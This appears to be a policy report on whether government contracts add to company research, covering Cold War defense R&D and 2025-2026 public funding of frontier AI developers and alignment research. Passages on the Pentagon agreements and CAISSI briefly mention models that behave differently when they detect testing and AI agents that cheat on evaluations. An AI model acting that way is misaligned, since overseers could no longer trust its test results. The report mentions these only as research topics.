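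The figure of 19 deserves caution. Share prices fell after about half of the awards. The economists attribute these falls to other news, because they think winning a contract is unlikely to harm a company, and use a statistical model to separate the contract's effect from everything else. A small error in the estimated percentage could also easily make a large company's contract look far more valuable than it is. A rise of 0.1 percent in the value of a $50 billion company is $50 million, more than the $41 million in research contracts that companies received on an average award date.

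The pattern across companies is more informative than the average. Contracts that investors valued highly tended to precede noncompetitive production contracts, but not competitive ones, and only at companies that were large or did their own manufacturing. The guaranteed-demand model predicts this pattern, and the evidence comes from a different kind of data than the results on papers and spending.

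### Defense research in other countries

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied government-funded research across industries in the mostly rich OECD countries and at individual companies in France. To predict each industry's funding, they divided changes in a country's total defense research budget among industries in fixed proportions. Wars and elections can change the national budget, and no single industry has much influence on it, so these predictions are largely independent of an industry's own technology.

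On average, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. For the more than 12,500 French companies, Cioaca reports that private research spending rose by €0.85 for each public euro, an additionality of 1.85. The public money includes grants as well as contracts, so the result does not depend on guaranteed demand alone.

If the supply of scientists is limited, higher research spending may only raise their salaries. Moretti and colleagues found that the extra private research raised productivity, which suggests that at least some of the money bought useful work. They also found that public funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad, a benefit that a study of one country's companies would miss.

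### Design competitions

In an influential 1988 study, Frank Lichtenberg examined how American companies respond to federal design competitions, in which an agency chooses among rival technical proposals. He followed 169 contractors from 1979 to 1984 and, according to Cioaca, found that each additional dollar of competitive procurement raised a company's own R&D by 54 cents. Lichtenberg thought companies invested to win the first contract because much larger orders, awarded without competition, usually followed.

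Lichtenberg's 54 cents is per dollar of everything the government bought competitively, including finished equipment, while the 53 cents in the newer American study is per dollar of research contracts. His estimate cannot be used in the additionality formula, because most of the public money it counts was not for research. It is more useful as evidence that companies will spend their own money to win a large customer.

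An older study by Levy and Terleckyj separated federal research contracts with industry from federal money for universities and private laboratories. Using national totals, it found 27 cents of private research for each dollar of contracts, as Knott (2025) reports in *Has Corporate Science Really Declined*. The money for universities and private laboratories had no significant effect on what companies spent. National totals cannot separate the effect of contracts from other events in the same years, so the later studies of individual companies and industries are more reliable.

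### Open and specified topics

The results are less consistent for small companies. The Small Business Innovation Research program reserves part of federal research money for them, and Cioaca cites two studies of its effects. Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that the program's awards replaced companies' own research spending. Sabrina Howell found in 2017 that the program's Energy Department grants increased patenting, especially at companies short of money.

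How an agency defines the topic may explain some of this. The Air Force traditionally asked small companies for proposals on specified subjects, then also began to accept proposals on any subject. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compared companies that narrowly won a contract between 2017 and 2019 with those that narrowly missed one. Companies just above and below the cutoff should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the contract.

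Cioaca reports that winning an open-topic contract made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to win a later Defense Department contract outside the program. It also increased the number and quality of the company's patents. Contracts on specified subjects had no significant effect on patents. These results seem to favor letting companies choose their own subjects, as contractors did with their independent research.

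In De Chiara and Iossa's model in *Public Procurement as a Demand-Side Policy* (2019), a company with money of its own may have one project that is useful to the public but unprofitable, and another that it would fund itself. If the agency accepts either, the company may submit the profitable one, and the public pays for research that would have happened anyway. An agency can avoid this by specifying the useful project, but it may also draw the company away from good work it was about to do.

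Open calls are better when companies cannot afford either project, because there is no private spending to replace. The Air Force's small companies were often in that position. Large companies can usually afford their own research, so an agency that lets them choose the subject runs a greater risk of paying for work they had already budgeted for.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Public money measured | Extra company research per unit of public money | Additionality |
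|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Terleckyj | Federal research contracts, national totals | $0.27 | 1.27 |
| Belenzon and Cioaca | Federal research contracts to listed companies | $0.53 | 1.53, or less if overhead repaid some of it |
| Moretti and colleagues, French companies | Research grants and contracts | €0.85 | 1.85 |
| Lichtenberg | All competitive federal purchases | $0.54 | Not comparable |
| Wallsten | Awards to small businesses | Negative | Below 1 |

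The studies of large companies and whole industries found that public money did not, on average, replace private research, but their estimates of how much it added differ. This is partly because the studies count different things as public money, and partly because of the correction for how agencies choose companies, which raises the estimate more than tenfold in the American data.

The disagreement about small companies is more important for policy. A small company without a factory has less to gain from a production order, and if it already has enough money for its best project, an award may replace the company's own spending. Company size also affects how much research the country gains. When a large contractor hires renowned scientists, some of them leave universities or other companies, so the increase at the contractor overstates the national gain.

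### Research on the safety of a company's own product

These studies measure spending, papers, patents, hiring and share prices, none of which separates research that makes a product more capable from research that makes it safer. A contractor's additional papers would count the same whether they were about failures of its equipment or new uses for it. The American company data also end in 2015, before OpenAI or Anthropic had sold anything.

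The kind of replacement that would matter most for alignment research may not show up in a company's total research spending. For example, an AI company might spend $5 billion a year of its own money on research, including $50 million on alignment. If the government gives it a $20 million contract for alignment research, the company could assign some of its existing alignment staff to the contract and spend the $20 million it saves on making its models more capable. Its own research spending would still be $5 billion, so additionality for research as a whole would be 1. For alignment research it would be 0, because the company would be doing the same $50 million of work with $30 million of its own money and $20 million of the government's.

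## Did the sponsor steer the research, and what happened when the money left?

A contract can change what a company's scientists work on even if the research budget stays the same size. Historians have argued about this kind of influence since 1987, when Paul Forman concluded in a study of American physics from 1940 to 1960 that military money had turned the field toward the sponsor's needs. Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 that Forman was assuming the field had a natural course it would otherwise have taken. Both wrote mainly about universities, so their arguments need some adjustment to fit company laboratories.

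### Forman's case and Kevles's reply

Forman's study relied heavily on funding figures. According to Kaiser (2020), a physicist and historian who discussed the study in an MIT lecture, spending on basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for basic research in academic physics in 1949 and 98 percent by 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

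Forman also looked at what physicists studied. According to Hashimoto's review of the debate, *Science after 1940* (1998), Forman cited a comparison of atomic physics in America and Europe and attributed the Americans' practical, instrument-centered style to their work on weapons. Forman thought American physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy," a phrase Wang quotes in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995).

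Kevles doubted that physics has a true path that money could divert it from. According to Hashimoto's summary, Kevles replied that particle physicists may follow their field's own questions toward a deeper understanding of nature, but the problems in many other subjects come from technology, as those in fluid mechanics come from ships and aircraft. Wang writes that Kevles also thought military sponsorship made physics more diverse and that most physicists welcomed the sponsorship.

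The funding percentages show how much physics depended on defense agencies, but they are weak evidence of how much those agencies changed it. They include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons complex but also paid for particle accelerators with no direct military use. According to Kevles's *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995), the government valued such research for national prestige and as insurance, in case it unexpectedly produced something important to security.

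Kevles's reply has a weakness too, because physicists could have welcomed military subjects and still been responding to the sponsor's priorities. Kevles himself quotes a Defense Department directive that described basic research "as an integral part of programmed research committed to specific military aims."

The comparison with Europe is more direct evidence of a change in content, but European physicists also had much less money after the war, which could explain some of the difference in style. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) uses the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that Forman's side treats as the best examples of distortion, and finds that the same scientists worked on military devices and fundamental questions at the same time. The historian Roger Geiger, whom Hashimoto quotes, argued that university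 research would have been far smaller without military support, which would have been the greater distortion.

### Steering in company laboratories

Nobody knows what physics would have become without the armed services, but it is easier to guess what a company's laboratory would have done. It would probably have worked on something the company could sell to other customers, so those customers' needs give a rough idea of what the military changed.

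Hashimoto writes that Bell pursued silicon transistors instead of germanium ones to meet a military order, while the Japanese electronics industry concentrated on germanium. Transistors in television sets did not have to survive strong radiation or temperatures above 100°C. Silicon later became the standard material for chips, so in this case the military pushed Bell toward a technology that civilian customers eventually wanted too.

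The armed services had much less influence on research they did not pay for. The National Research Council notes that the Cold War had no strong effect on telecommunications research in the 1950s, most of which AT&T did itself for civilian purposes. AT&T's military research, by contrast, followed the services' requirements closely.

Military sponsors had more influence over laser research, because few other customers wanted lasers in the 1960s. Each service wanted weapons for its own missions. By 1980 their high-energy laser programs had cost $1.5 billion without producing a weapon they could use in the field. Low-energy lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs cost about as much and worked well. Seidel (1988), in *How the Military Responded to the Laser*, blames competition between the services for a premature shift from research to development and to larger devices.

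Companies had good reason to go along with that shift. Jack Ruina, who directed ARPA in the early 1960s, complained that industry naturally preferred Army and Air Force laser programs to ARPA's because the services could offer big development contracts. The prospect of later orders encouraged companies to put their own money into research and also gave the buyer more influence over what they studied.

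Hashimoto thinks the word "distortion" fits technology better than science, because military projects probably drew good researchers and equipment away from civilian industry. Military products were also often too expensive for ordinary customers. The argument is plausible, but the studies of company spending found that contracts did not, on average, replace companies' own research. Spending figures cannot show whether the military got the better engineers.

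### How a sponsor controls research

The mildest control is the choice of topic. An agency announces which problems it will pay to solve, and companies propose research that fits. Other controls restrict who can do the work and who can learn the results:

| Control | How it works | Does it affect research a company paid for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic selection | The agency funds proposals that meet its needs | Indirectly, if the company hopes to sell the result to the agency |
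| Classification | The government limits information to cleared people who need it for their work | Usually only if the research uses classified information or the government controls the results |
| Security clearances | The government decides who may work on a classified project | Usually not |
| Review before publication | The company must get approval before it publishes | Usually only if the publication discusses the contract |
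| Patent secrecy order | The patent office withholds a patent and forbids disclosure | Yes |

A patent secrecy order can affect a company that has no government contract. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can ask for an order if it believes that publishing an invention would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation.

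When a sponsor reviews research before publication, it is usually because the contract requires it. A long-standing Defense Department clause forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about their work without the contracting officer's approval. The clause exempts projects that the department has agreed in writing are fundamental research.

Universities resisted secrecy more than companies did. According to Killian's *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts* (1982), practically all of them banned secret research from their campuses after the Second World War. Those that still managed classified projects mostly put them in separate laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Companies already kept commercial secrets and had no comparable tradition of open research to protect.

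Secrecy did have drawbacks for companies. Hashimoto summarizes a 1984 book, *The Militarization of High Technology*, which argued that people on classified projects knew too little about other groups' work and became too specialized to be very useful in ordinary industrial research.

### The classified laser

Secrecy delayed research at companies during the race to build the first laser. When ARPA agreed in 1959 to pay Technical Research Group for its laser project, Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs and Charles Townes had already published the basic concept in a physics journal, and ARPA had sent the company's proposal to reviewers without classifying it. According to Hecht's *The First Time the Laser Was Classified*, an argument between Bell Labs and ARPA that year led to the project being classified and delayed laser work at both.

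Accounts differ on how prominent weapons were in Gordon Gould's plan. Hecht notes that Gould's proposal did not mention laser weapons, while Optica, the optics society, reports that Gould suggested lasers might eventually be powerful enough to destroy targets. ARPA's reviewers were interested in nearer-term uses, including communications and range finding. The Pentagon refused Gould a clearance because he had been involved with communism in his youth.

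Hughes probably beat its rivals to the first working laser partly because Maiman chose ruby, which Schawlow had considered unsuitable. Secrecy was also a factor, because Technical Research Group's larger budget came with restrictions that Hughes avoided by paying for the project itself.

A sponsor could also limit what a company did with finished research. *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich, 2002) reports that Lockheed, the largest military contractor in Silicon Valley, earned about half its revenue from programs so secret that the government did not officially acknowledge them. The Pentagon often blocked attempts to sell sensitive military technology commercially. Lockheed knew how to build reconnaissance satellites but was poorly prepared to compete in the communications satellite market.

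### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts

Kevles reports that defense projects paid for more than half of industrial research from 1956. Total federal R&D spending quadrupled between 1957 and 1967, to $16.5 billion a year, but the growth had ended by the late 1960s. Critics of the Vietnam War objected to the military's role in universities, and fiscal conservatives objected to the cost. Some defense officials also disliked spending so much on basic research. Hashimoto suggests that this attitude influenced the Defense Department's Project Hindsight study.

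In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, added a section to the military authorization bill barring the Pentagon from financing any research not directly related to a specific military purpose. Congress dropped the section from the next year's bill, but Kevles writes that the Pentagon "took it lastingly to heart."

Mansfield mainly wanted to reduce the military's influence in universities, and the amendment probably had less effect on companies. Most of their military work was developing particular weapons, which easily met the requirement. The similar test that Congress applied to contractors' independent research in 1970 did not reduce what the Defense Department paid. The federal share of company R&D roughly halved between 1964 and 1980, but companies' own growing budgets and general federal cuts explain much of that decline, and no separate figure exists for the amendment's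 effect.

The figures for all federal R&D from Kevles include universities and government laboratories. Flamm gives the federal share at companies that made computer hardware:

| Period | All federal R&D spending | Federal share of R&D at computer hardware companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | Quadrupled, without adjusting for inflation | From about 60% in the 1950s to about a third in the mid-1960s |
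| 1967 to the mid-1970s | Fell by 20% after inflation | 22% in 1975 |
| Late 1970s and 1980s | Rose to 20% above its 1967 level after inflation | 13% in 1980 and 15% in the mid-1980s |
| Early 1990s | Fell | 6% in 1990 and 0.6% in 1995 |

The largest part of the increase under Presidents Carter and Reagan went to the Defense Department, which spent some of it on semiconductors, lasers and optics. Yet the federal share of research at computer companies rose by only about two percentage points. By then the commercial market was growing so fast that even a large military budget had little effect on the industry's total research.

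After the Cold War, federal research money for computer hardware companies nearly disappeared. According to Flamm, industry-funded research at these companies fell by about two-thirds between 1990 and 1995. Combined with the drop in the federal share from 6 percent to 0.6 percent, this implies that federal research payments to them fell by about 97 percent.

Some of that decline may be due to reclassification. IBM did about 45 percent of the hardware industry's own research in 1990, and government statisticians may have moved the company to another category once software and services became its largest business. But Flamm still found a decline in industry-funded research after adding software and service companies to the 1995 total. Companies that remained in the hardware category also spent a smaller share of their sales on research than before.

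### Dependence on budgets and strategy

Contracts allowed laboratories to work for years on technology that had no commercial customer, but the work depended on the government's budget and its view of the next threat. Whirlwind, the MIT computer project that gave IBM core memory, nearly lost most of its Navy funding. The project's leader had planned to spend $875,000 over two years. By 1949, Whirlwind was using almost 65 percent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics research budget, according to the National Research Council. The Navy planned to cut Whirlwind's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951.

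The Air Force kept Whirlwind going because it needed the computer for SAGE. Otherwise, Navy budget cuts might have ended the project before IBM could learn anything from it. A commercial investor facing the same costs and no clear product would probably have stopped funding it earlier.

TRW, a defense contractor, had the opposite experience. In the 1980s it competed with Boeing to develop a free-electron laser that could shoot down missiles for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The Pentagon canceled TRW's project in 1988 as support for the program collapsed. *Laser Labs Go Back to the Future* (2006) reports that after half a billion dollars of investment, the laser had reached only 11 watts, about a billionth of the power the Pentagon would need. Company executives had still been promising that a weapon was close.

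The government had good technical reasons to stop paying for TRW's laser, and a commercial sponsor might have stopped sooner, since the laser produced only 11 watts. But the government kept paying despite the poor performance until missile defense was no longer a national priority.

### Which companies kept their research

Silicon Valley's defense contractors faced several of these cuts, and how they fared depended heavily on what else they could sell. Heinrich mostly reports sales, profits and products rather than research budgets, so the evidence is better on which companies survived than on how much research they kept.

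Varian Associates made klystrons, tubes that amplify microwaves for radar. In 1951 a $1.5 million Defense Department loan paid for its new laboratory. In 1963, when the military was buying 65 percent of Varian's output, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cut purchases of microwave tubes to reduce the Pentagon's stocks. Varian lost $1 million in 1964 and hurried into commercial markets, but semiconductors were already replacing its tubes in many civilian uses.

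By 1966 Varian had reduced the military share of its sales to 46 percent. It bought other companies and added medical instruments and chipmaking equipment, but its research lost the clear focus of the 1950s. Diversification kept the company alive, but it still depended on defense. After another sharp loss in 1971, new managers gradually raised the military share back to 60 percent. Varian was a $1 billion company by the mid-1980s, although analysts still considered it badly run.

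Watkins-Johnson, a smaller maker of microwave tubes, responded differently to McNamara's cuts, adding new specialized products but continuing to make equipment for electronic reconnaissance. This strategy protected its expertise as long as the military kept buying that equipment. Heinrich describes it as the most profitable microwave tube company in Silicon Valley in the 1970s. When defense markets shrank in the late 1980s, Watkins-Johnson and Lockheed were among the contractors that struggled to move into civilian products.

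Several larger companies from outside the region, including General Electric and Zenith, had also opened microwave divisions there in the 1950s, but most did not last through the 1960s. A parent company with plenty of commercial income could keep such a laboratory going, or close it and put the money into a more promising business.

The chipmakers were in a much better position because they had found other customers before the cuts came. By the 1970s the semiconductor industry got only a tenth of its sales from military contracts. Advanced Micro Devices and National Semiconductor concentrated on standard chips they could make in huge numbers. In the 1980s, Japanese competition in memory chips threatened them more than cuts in military spending did.

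The Pentagon then helped some Silicon Valley companies respond to that competition by paying for research on new products and production methods. Its contracts also helped start companies that designed specialized chips. Heinrich credits the research with laying part of the technical groundwork for the region's recovery in the 1990s. Some of the knowledge therefore survived in new companies even as older contractors declined.

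AT&T and IBM had enough commercial income to keep their laboratories when particular military programs ended, as AT&T did with Bell Labs after its missile defense work. But commercial income could shrink too. In the early 1990s, computer companies cut the research they funded themselves just as federal contracts were disappearing, so neither source made up for the loss of the other.

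## What do governments pay frontier AI developers for, and does any of it fund alignment research?

The largest known government agreements with frontier AI developers mostly pay for adapting AI models to military work. They are worth a tiny share of what these companies earn, whereas two Air Force programs brought in over half of IBM's domestic computer revenue in the 1950s. Governments fund alignment research through separate programs, and the developers are among the donors to Britain's best-known one.

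### The Pentagon agreements of 2025

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The awards came from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which helps the armed forces adopt AI. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025), in which a model works through a series of steps, such as gathering reports, comparing them and drafting a plan.

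The Pentagon used other transaction agreements for prototypes. Anthropic announced a two-year term, while the Pentagon's notice of OpenAI's award listed July 2026 as the expected completion date. These agreements do not automatically reimburse any of a company's independent research, so a developer that wants the Pentagon to help pay for its alignment research has to negotiate for it, either as part of the agreed work or through a higher price.

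The department also uses finished models. CDAO gave military commands and the Pentagon's central offices access to several of them through an Army system, and it worked with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1 through the GSA. At that price the companies were selling at a loss to win a customer, and the sales left no profit to fund research.

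### What the companies agreed to do

The 2025 announcements gave few details of the work. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* added many more, drawn from over 400 pages of contract documents that the site obtained through a lawsuit. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages.

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The intended uses include combat, intelligence and logistics. The companies also agreed to keep refining their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In Cold War terms, this is closer to development than to research, because the sponsor wants working technology for a use it already has in mind.

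All four agreements also have an information-sharing clause. The Pentagon can give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on those plans and brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to tell the department how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

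The Pentagon gets advice from engineers who know the newest models, and the companies learn what their customer will want next. That knowledge could be worth more to a developer than the payments, particularly if it helps the company win later orders. The Navy supported Engineering Research Associates after the Second World War partly for a similar reason, to keep access to people it could not easily employ itself.

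The clause in the agreements closest to alignment research covers "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises." Companies predict what could go wrong with their upcoming models so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. Good forecasts would draw on alignment research, such as evidence that a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. But the department is paying companies to explain what they already know or expect. The parts of the clause The Intercept quotes don't require new experiments or training methods.

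The forecasts may also be of limited value. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers' risk forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to emphasize dangers that suited the companies. She prefers independent assessments. She was criticizing developers' forecasts in general, since the ones written for the Pentagon are not public.

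Later versions of the agreements added work, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. Some of this work could involve testing or controlling AI systems. The released text therefore shows the agreements' original purpose more fully than it shows what the Pentagon has ordered since.

### From prototypes to classified networks

The prototypes became the basis of AI tools that the department now runs on its classified networks. OpenAI amended its agreement on February 27, 2026, to allow this. The amendment also lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help staff install and use the system. The government redacted the amendment's entire section on system oversight. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies'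 classified-network agreements. The released papers also include language about how often OpenAI's models should refuse requests, but OpenAI and the department say this was a draft that they left out of the final contract.

On May 1, 2026, the department signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. SpaceX had absorbed xAI that February. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the department would use the systems for "lawful operational use" but gives no dollar amounts. More than 1.3 million defense personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, in its first five months.

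The step from prototype to wide use follows the Cold War pattern in which research contracts led to orders. Three of the four developers that received prototype agreements in 2025 also received agreements for classified networks. Companies without 2025 awards received classified-network agreements too, so a prototype agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient.

These later agreements could eventually bring in far more money than the prototypes did, but they are for using models. A large purchase of that kind gives a company no particular reason to do alignment research beyond what its military customer can check. If officers can see that a system misreads orders, the company has to fix it. The company can much more easily ignore a tendency that appears only in rare circumstances or only in more capable models.

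### Ceilings and payments

Under the original 2025 agreements, which news reports often call "$200 million contracts," each company could receive at most $200 million. The department does not have to spend that much. It commits funds as it orders work and pays them out later, usually at milestones.

| Amount | Meaning | The 2025 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The most the department can spend without changing the agreement | $200 million per company, or $800 million in all |
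| Obligation | Money the department has legally committed | Just under $2 million for OpenAI when it received the award |
| Payment | Money the company has received | No figure in CDAO's announcement |

The Pentagon's notice of OpenAI's award lists an initial obligation of just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the contract's ceiling. The department has presumably committed more since then, especially after the move to classified networks, but the small first obligation shows why the ceiling should not be treated as income.

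### How much $200 million matters to a developer

If Anthropic received the whole $200 million in equal payments over two years, it would get $25 million a quarter. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives figures from the company's securities filing that put this amount in perspective:

| Anthropic's figures | Amount | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
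| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 0.15% |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | 4.4% |

These shares are upper limits, and Anthropic may have received little or nothing in the third quarter of 2026 because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Even combined, the four companies' ceilings come to $100 million a quarter, or 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue. To provide half of that revenue, as the Air Force did for IBM's domestic computer business, the Pentagon would have to pay Anthropic $8.5 billion a quarter, 340 times the maximum under the agreement.

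The figure fell from 1.8 percent to 0.15 percent in one year. The military lost influence over chipmakers in a similar way, as commercial sales outgrew its purchases, but that took most of two decades. A public contract that looks substantial when an agency designs it could be a minor account by the time work begins.

Comparing the payments with the operating loss can also mislead because the company has to spend money to do the work. If it spent $22.5 million on engineers and computing to earn $25 million, it would keep $2.5 million, which would reduce the loss by less than half a percent. Only that $2.5 million would be available for research the Pentagon had not ordered.

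A contract too small to affect a developer's finances can still change how much alignment research the developer does, if the money pays for that research directly. If one researcher costs $1 million a year, including salary and computing, the maximum of $100 million a year would pay for 100 people. That would be a large research group for most laboratories, although large experiments on the newest models could use up the money with far fewer staff.

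### What CAISSI does with developers

The federal office that works most closely with developers on safety is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. The newest name uses "Super Intelligence," the term that an executive order of September 29, 2026, directed federal agencies to adopt for AI.

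The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It concentrates on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also writes security guidelines and examines foreign models, including for backdoors. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

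In May 2026 the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow the government to test models before and after release. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, since evaluators learn little about whether a model can plan a cyberattack if it refuses to try. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified settings.

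NIST's announcement does not mention payment in either direction. CAISI gets early access to models and to the developers' technical staff, and the developers get tests by people who know about threats that the government keeps secret. The center's whole budget for 2026 is about what Anthropic earned in 80 minutes that summer, so it could hardly pay developers much.

Most of this is security research, but some of it overlaps with alignment. The center has published work on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and an agent that cheats is pursuing something other than what its tester intended. NIST also lists guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute. Such work can reveal an alignment problem and make it harder for a developer to ignore, but the developer still has to pay for the research that would solve it.

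### CAISSI's budget

Congress set aside $10 million for the center in fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked appropriators for full funding. Three different amounts are under discussion for 2027:

| Proposal | Amount for CAISSI | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
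| President's budget request | $27 million | Pay for more staff and faster testing |
| House Appropriations Committee | Up to $15 million | Fund the center, including grants for AI chip security |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million a year through 2032 | Authorize spending, without providing the money |

In its budget request, NIST asks for $16 million on top of an existing base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation, puts the total at $28 million. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations, and is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values." NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

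Of the requested increase, about $5.1 million would go to pay and benefits, about $3 million to research and development contracts, and about $0.8 million to grants. Even if the center gave all of the contract and grant money to one frontier developer for alignment research, that developer would receive less than $4 million. NIST's stated purposes for the increase do not include alignment research by developers.

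The administration favors AI testing over much of NIST's other work. The same request would cut quantum research by 32 percent and biotechnology by 35 percent. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) would give the center less money, and wants part of it to fund grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location. Those grants could help keep powerful chips from people who shouldn't have them, but they have little to do with alignment.

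The House Science Committee's bill would give the center a permanent basis in law. The committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" for the center's duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. An authorization only permits Congress to provide the money, so the center's funding would still depend on the appropriations bill.

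The House and Senate have not agreed on that bill. The Senate's proposals appeared in November, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the temporary law now funding the government expires on December 11, 2026. Until Congress passes a full-year bill, all the 2027 figures are proposals.

### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain has a public program specifically for alignment research. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, as do philanthropies and public bodies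 from Britain, Canada and Australia.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility and originality, invited 101 full proposals, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a separate board then chose 60 projects. The total works out to an average of about £450,000 per project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

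Three projects illustrate the range. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language people can follow. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could guide AI systems, including the effects of making a system forget some of what it learns. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. Today's methods can produce very capable models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on.

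All three address basic questions whose answers would help any developer, and a single company has the least reason to fund that kind of research alone. The sums are small by the industry's standards, but the fund can also offer cloud computing and paid access to AI models, which lets academics run experiments their universities could not afford.

The Alignment Project reverses the Cold War flow of money. The Army paid Bell Labs to study missile defense because it wanted the result and Bell had the experts. In the Alignment Project, companies with large laboratories help pay outsiders, and a government institute runs the competition. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, who said that no single organization could solve the hardest problems and that the field needs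 "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches." She described OpenAI's contribution as an addition to its own alignment work.

That is a sensible reason, and a company that funds outsiders cannot simply move its own alignment staff to other work and bill the government. But the company might have given the money to universities anyway, or might spend less on its own alignment team because outsiders are doing more. OpenAI's £5.6 million, roughly $7.5 million, is about 4 percent of the ceiling on its 2025 Pentagon agreement.

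Outside researchers also have less access to models than a developer's own staff. They can study open models or use a company's released models through a paid service, but staff can examine models during training and before release. Some alignment problems may appear first in those models. The British fund can strengthen the general science of alignment, but it cannot fully replace research inside the developers because it does not give its researchers this access.

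The program's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said a second round would open that summer, but *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely." The institute expects to offer other academic grants. Alignment researchers who gave up other work in the hope of a second grant now face the same problem as Varian's tube engineers in the 1960s, whose main customer cut its orders.

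### American research programs

The US government spends far more on AI research than the Alignment Project does, but most of that money is for purposes other than alignment. The National Science Foundation (NSF) invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. This includes fundamental research, the use of AI in other sciences, and studies of AI's economic and social effects. Some of it may also support alignment, because research on how models learn can serve several purposes.

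NSF has funded safety research more directly. In 2023 it made about $11 million in grants through a program on safe learning-enabled systems. The grants supported university researchers working on how to guarantee that systems trained on data stay within safe limits. As in Britain, some of the money came from private donors, in this case Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

DARPA, the Pentagon's long-term research agency, has come closer to paying companies for alignment work. Its In the Moment program studies decisions with no single right answer, such as which casualty to treat first when there are too few medics. Researchers measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of people others would trust to decide. Kitware, a software company in the program, has steered language models toward the priorities of a chosen human decision-maker.

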